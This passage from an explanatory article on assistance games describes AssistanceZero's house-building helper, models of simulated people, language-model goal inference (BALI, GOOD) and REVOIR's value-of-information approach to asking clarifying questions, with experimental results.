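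The plans come from houses that people had built in an earlier study, with some kept for testing. Previous assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals, but this one has more than 10⁴⁰⁰, so a helper cannot store a value or even a probability for each. Laidlaw and colleagues instead train a neural network to predict the contents of every cell. With 1,100 cells and ten possible contents for each, its belief can be stored as only 11,000 numbers.

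This belief does not capture correlations between cells. If a wall is equally likely to be all stone or all wood, the network can only give each cell a probability of 0.5 for stone and 0.5 for wood. These probabilities are enough to score the next block because the reward is a sum over cells. When the person places the first stone, the network makes new predictions from the longer history and can raise the probability of stone along the whole wall.

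### Tree search with predicted people

AssistanceZero, the program, extends AlphaZero, which learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level. AlphaZero chooses moves by simulating many continuations, and the rules of the game supply the next position and the final result. In the building game, the next state depends on the person's action and the reward depends on the hidden plan. The network has to predict both. It also estimates the total reward still to come and suggests promising actions for the helper. Each simulation then has four steps:

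1. The program picks a helper action that has done well in earlier simulations, or that the network recommends and the search has seldom tried.
2. It draws an action for the person from the predicted probabilities and works out the new state.
3. It estimates the reward for both actions by averaging over the predicted plans.
4. It repeats these steps until it reaches a history that is new to the search. There it takes the network's estimate of the remaining reward and updates the averages for the actions that led there.

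In the third step, the program evaluates the helper's action using the belief held before the person acts, and the person's action using the belief held afterward. Only the person's action gives information about the plan, because the helper chose its own action without seeing the plan. Like POMCoP's search, this one therefore accounts for what the helper will learn later.

The network learns by building thousands of houses with a simulated person. Laidlaw and colleagues compared the result with helpers trained by PPO, a standard method of learning by trial and error, using 1,000 test episodes with a simulated person who imitates human builders:

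| Helper | House finished | Person's building actions | Built by the helper |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| PPO, best modified version | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

PPO has to learn both to infer the plan and to act on it from one noisy reward, which also depends on the person's actions. Early in training, most of the blocks it places are wrong, so it learns to do almost nothing. AssistanceZero learns to predict the plan separately. It did just as well when Laidlaw and colleagues switched off the search during the test, so the search was useful mainly for training the network. A version whose network had no memory of earlier steps didn't help the person.

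### Eight models of the person

Every result in the table depends on the simulated person. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore built eight models and compared them with human builders. Two learned to build by maximising reward: one with PPO, which approximates the Boltzmann model of noisy rationality, and one with AlphaZero. Three learned to imitate people from recordings of five builders, in 18 sessions, half of them with an experienced player as assistant. The other three combined imitation with tree search, so that the simulated person sought reward but stayed close to what people do. The table shows the reward-based models and the best version of each other kind:

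| Model | Typical probability given to a person's next action | House finished after 10 minutes | After 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO (roughly Boltzmann) | 0.0005% | 99% | 100% |
| AlphaZero | 0.1% | 100% | 100% |
| Imitation | 15% | 41% | 71% |
| Imitation with search | 14% | 75% | 91% |
| Human builders | – | 80% | 95% |

(The probabilities are geometric averages, converted from the published cross-entropies on the assumption that these use natural logarithms.)

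The reward-based models build much faster than people and predict people's actions very poorly. The imitation model predicts single actions best, but its small errors accumulate, so it finishes too little of the house. Adding search makes it slightly less accurate on each action but much more realistic over a whole session.

Laidlaw and colleagues then trained a helper with each model and tested every helper with all eight simulated people. The helpers trained on imitation with search did best, and those trained on the reward-based models did worst, probably because a helper trained with near-perfect builders treats a block placed by mistake as part of the plan. The earlier example of someone who absent-mindedly turned left shows the same problem. The Boltzmann model that Fern and colleagues started from is therefore a poor choice here, at least without their later corrections from observing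 the person.

The experiment is also evidence against their assumption that the person's next action depends only on the current state and the goal. An imitation model that remembers earlier actions predicts people better than one that does not (15% against 12%). Laidlaw and colleagues suggest that memory lets a model detect differences between people, such as skill level.

### Sixteen builders

For the final tests, Laidlaw and colleagues trained the helper with the best combination of imitation and search. In simulation, it cut the person's actions by 27%, from 245 to 179. They also trained a helper to predict the person's next action and take it when confident, much as a code-completion tool does, and tuned a version of that helper further to imitate an expert human assistant. These two helpers reduced the person's actions only to 240 and 241. The recordings of the expert came from just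 nine sessions, so the comparison does not show how well imitation would work with plenty of data.

Sixteen people then each built one house five times, first for practice and then, in varying order, alone, with the imitation-trained helper, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human. They did not know which assistant they had. They rated the imitation-trained helper 1.7 on a five-point scale of helpfulness, AssistanceZero 3.1 and the human expert 4.0. They needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone (p < 0.05, one-sided). Participants were impressed by how AssistanceZero learned from corrections. When it had placed several wrong blocks and the person broke one or two, it broke the rest.

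These people had already built the house at least once and could see its plan throughout, so they probably acted more purposefully than people designing a house as they went. The study shows that a helper trained only with simulated people can help real people build a house it has never seen, provided that the house is of a familiar kind.

### Goals that nobody has listed

A designer can describe every possible house in a grid of blocks without listing any, because the grid has a fixed format, but requests such as "something quick for dinner" have no such format. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) avoids this problem by not inferring a goal. Its helper tries to increase the person's empowerment, a measure of how much they can control their surroundings. The helper would open both doors in the building if both could stay open, but would have no particular reason to fetch flour for someone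 baking bread.

Language models offer another way, because they can suggest goals as the interaction goes on. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025) describes two such systems. GOOD, by Ma and colleagues, keeps probabilities for goals written in ordinary language. To update each probability, a language model plays a user who has that goal and estimates how likely that user would have been to say what the person said. In BALI, Ghose and colleagues' own system, a language model proposes goals and scores each one against the person's actions as well as their words, and BALI adds or drops goals as the evidence changes.

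The test compared BALI and GOOD on 967 simulated cooking sessions, with 30 recipes and preferences such as "sweet" and "breakfast". Neither system had the list of recipes. Before BALI asked any questions, both systems ranked the correct dish first about 57% of the time. But the robot using GOOD caused 13.4 unnecessary steps per session, compared with 4.9 for BALI. GOOD, as used in this test, acted only on the most probable dish, while BALI added up each action's usefulness across all the plausible dishes, which resembles the QMDP rule. BALI also looked a few steps ahead and used the person's past actions, so the test does not show how much each difference contributed.

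BALI cut its unnecessary steps to 4.1 by asking roughly two questions per session. The figure fell to 1.6 with the list of 30 recipes, and to zero with the list and thousands of examples of how to cook each dish. Knowing the possible goals therefore still helps a great deal, as does a good model of how people pursue them. The simulated cooks made no mistakes and never changed their minds. Their recipes were ordinary dishes such as stews and smoothies, which a language model could easily suggest, so the test did not include goals it would be unlikely to suggest. In three trials with a real robot arm, the participants came from the research group, and the robot took 12 to 14 seconds to choose each action.

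BALI asks when its uncertainty is high compared with the cost of interrupting, which is greatest just after a question. In the notation used earlier for entropy, it asks if

H(g) > C(t) · log n

where n is the number of plausible goals and C(t) is the current cost. If four dishes have probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the entropy is 68% of its maximum, so BALI asks when C(t) is below 0.68. The rule takes no account of what the robot would do with the answer. BALI would ask about the two soups before chopping the onions.

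### Whether the answer is worth having

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) returns to the value of information. Its system, REVOIR, treats a conversation as an assistance game and fixes a model of the user, which turns the game into a POMDP. In the question-answering tests, REVOIR's belief is a weighted set of five possible meanings of the request. A language model writes the meanings and scores how well each fits the conversation.

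To evaluate a question, REVOIR samples a possible meaning from its belief and has a language model answer as a user with that meaning would. It then updates the belief and estimates how good its best response would be. It subtracts a penalty for the user's effort in reading the question and writing the answer, and asks the question only if the result is higher than the value of responding immediately. It looks only one question ahead, so it can miss questions that are useful only in combination, as in Boutilier's example with seven outcomes.

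REVOIR also allows for the user correcting a wrong response. Suppose someone asks who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, and the helper thinks they mean the 1947 film with probability 0.7 and the 1994 remake with probability 0.3. A right answer is worth 1, a wrong one is worth nothing, and a question has a penalty of 0.2. If the conversation ends with the answer, answering immediately is worth 0.7 and asking is worth 0.8. If the user can correct the helper, also with a penalty of 0.2, answering immediately is worth

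0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.94

Asking incurs a penalty every time, while a correction incurs one only when the guess is wrong. The helper should then ask first only if a wrong answer does more than about 0.47 of harm in this example, beyond the penalty for the correction. The case for asking is stronger when a helper is about to delete a file than when it answers a trivia question.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested this on ambiguous factual questions with simulated users who could correct answers. These are the averages per conversation for a small language model, Llama-3.1-8B:

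| How the helper decides | Questions | Corrections | Quality of the final answer (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers immediately | 0 | 0 | 0.495 |
| Value of information (REVOIR) | 1.00 | 1.25 | 0.564 |
| Expected reduction in uncertainty | 2.24 | 1.39 | 0.560 |
| Asks until uncertainty is low | 9.91 | 1.95 | 0.541 |
| Language model reasons in words, with no explicit belief | 4.45 | 0.64 | 0.568 |
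| Has the correct answer from the start | 0 | 0 | 0.619 |

The three methods with an explicit belief represent it in the same way, so they differ mainly in how they decide. The helper that asked until it was nearly certain asked the user ten questions and still gave worse answers than REVOIR. The helper that reasoned in words gave slightly better answers than REVOIR but needed more than twice as many questions and corrections. With another model, GPT-5.4-mini, it asked very few questions and gave less accurate answers, and raising the reasoning effort above its low setting reduced the number of questions further.

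With some reasoning, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's direct answers scored higher than every method that asked questions, because it tended to list the actors from all the versions of the film. The scoring did not penalise length, but a user would have to read the whole list. A helper that acts instead of answering can seldom carry out every possible request at once.

The second test involved household tasks, such as making an omelette for someone with unstated preferences about milk or the order of serving. REVOIR satisfied 49.5% of new users' preferences, about as many as a helper that always asked, but it asked one-eleventh as many questions. When given examples of other users' preferences, it satisfied 56%. A model trained to ask useful questions satisfied about 44% and asked five times as many questions as REVOIR.

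### When the model of the person is wrong

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac point out that how a robot updates its belief depends on the person's whole policy as well as on the action it has just seen. A wrong model of the person can therefore distort every inference, but the amount of harm depends on the kind of error.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues ran a test with an inattentive user who, one time in five, responded to a question or answer with a remark such as "Just go with your best guess." Although REVOIR's internal model did not include such replies, REVOIR still gave the best answers when the conversation ended with the helper's response. When users could correct it, REVOIR gave the best answers with the larger of two language models and scored within 0.004 of the best with the smaller one.

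This error does little damage because an empty reply wastes a turn but does not point to the wrong meaning. In the film example, let p be the probability of the likelier meaning. If a fifth of questions get no useful reply and p is 0.7, asking is worth 0.74 instead of 0.8, which still makes it the right choice. The helper chooses wrongly only when p is between 0.75 and 0.8, and then loses at most 0.04.

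Misleading evidence does more harm, as it did when the robot in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* misread people's early experiments. In *Summarizing and reviewing my earliest ML research paper*, a co-author later wrote that if the person almost always suggests the best option, the robot can do well by taking whichever option they suggest most often. The difficulty comes entirely from the person still learning what they like.

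Errors in a simulated user can also affect both the helper and the test of it. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues asked nine people to read finished conversations and judge whether the last answer would have satisfied them. Their judgments matched the simulated user's in 72 of 89 cases, but they rejected only eight of the 18 answers that the simulated user rejected. Real users might therefore correct a helper less often than these results suggest, and some would be content with an answer to a question they had not meant to ask.

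People can also be wrong about the world, like a cook who asks the helper to open the wrong cupboard. *BASIS* (2026) tests language models on requests that follow from a false belief and would leave the user's problem unsolved if carried out. The model has to infer what the user believes, infer the relevant facts about the user, and propose a solution. It does these once as three separate tasks and once with instructions to base the solution on the two inferences. Comparing the results can show whether a model that fails to help inferred the user's belief incorrectly, or inferred it correctly but did not use it.
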